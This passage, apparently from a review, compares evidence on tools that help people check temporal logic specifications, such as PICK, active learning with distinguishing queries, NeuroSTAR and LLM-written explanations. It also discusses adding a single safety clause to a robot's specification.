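PICK also works with linear temporal logic. After judging a median of 8 to 13 sequences per problem, people with essentially no knowledge of the logic did as well as people trained in it. The trained people were participants in the earlier research on misconceptions, who had to work with the formulas themselves, so the two groups did different tasks. Still, this is the best result for any of these aids, and PICK achieved it by having people judge sequences instead of reading formulas.

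PICK concentrates on examples that separate the candidate specifications, so it can miss an error that all of them share. If every candidate for the waiting robot's specification ended its ban at time 15, they would all accept the plan that waits, and PICK would not prioritize showing that plan to the user.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further by having the learner search through up to 5.1 million formulas. The user only has to label sequences as acceptable or not, but can also give hints by answering questions such as whether something required is missing. When the learner compared all the remaining formulas, it identified all 36 target formulas, using ten initial examples and an average of fewer than seven further queries. Correct hints cut the number of queries by up to 16%.

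However, the user in these experiments was a program, and people make labeling mistakes. The learner discards every formula that contradicts a label, so one mistaken label would permanently remove the correct formula. In pilot studies of PICK, a single vote eliminated a candidate, and many participants eliminated all of them, so PICK now requires two votes.

Checking only examples that break a formula can also miss errors. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) generated formulas from the text of a driving code. For each formula, software produced a short sequence that broke it, and two of the researchers judged whether the sequence also broke the driving code. This check can expose a formula that forbids too much, but not one that forbids too little, such as the ban that ends at time 15, because the dangerous plan satisfies that formula and is never produced for review. The researchers acknowledge that their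 check does not validate the whole formula, and suggest adding sequences that the formula accepts.

There is less evidence for other aids. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes writing rules for dangerous traffic situations with a tool that generates example signals for a formula. It reports that the tool helped even people with a background in logic, but the evidence is the team's own experience. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret formulas with and without explanations written by a language model, then revised the prompt that produced the explanations. Siu and colleagues' result for English text is a reason for caution about such explanations, since a reader with a correct translation of a formula must still work out everything the formula permits.

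### Adding one known rule

These experiments mostly test a harder job than the one many owners face. Someone who wants to keep the robot away from the red player does not have to notice that the existing ban ends at time 15. They can join a new clause to the specification with "and":

G[0,30] ¬(4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ 1 ≤ y ≤ 3)

The plan that waits is now forbidden, whatever the rest of the formula means. The owner has to get one clause right instead of understanding all of them. This doesn't help with changes inside an existing specification, such as repairing the green-light rule, or with dangers the owner has not thought of.

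None of these studies tested whether people can reliably add a known rule to an existing specification. The closest evidence is Greenman and colleagues' writing task, in which even the researchers got 28% of single sentences wrong. One of the sentences was a simple rule that a red light cannot stay on for three steps in a row. At least one participant left out the "always" it needs, which makes the rule apply only to the first three steps. People might do much better on an even simpler rule, such as "never enter this area", but none of these studies measured that.

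A second reply is that software can find the dangerous plan, so people needn't. This is clearly right for the waiting robot, because a program has to search only about 12,000 combinations of square, time, whether the robot has reached the goal and whether it has come too close to the red player. The program would find the losing plan almost instantly, and after the new clause is added it could confirm that a winning plan still exists.

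To check a specification, the program needs a correct statement of what counts as losing the game. An owner who can write that statement could simply add it as a rule. Hurley and colleagues used the game's winning conditions to stand in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". For those intentions, the program has nothing to check against. Greenman and colleagues add that if the same misunderstanding affects both the system and the formula, the software will find no counterexample.

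The algorithms for checking formulas are well tested, but there is less evidence on how well people check specifications with them. PICK shows that well-chosen examples help people choose between formulas. No study here gave people a program that searches for the most dangerous plan a specification permits, and then counted how many unsafe specifications they still approved. In Hurley and colleagues' feedback group, the software checked only the paths that participants drew.
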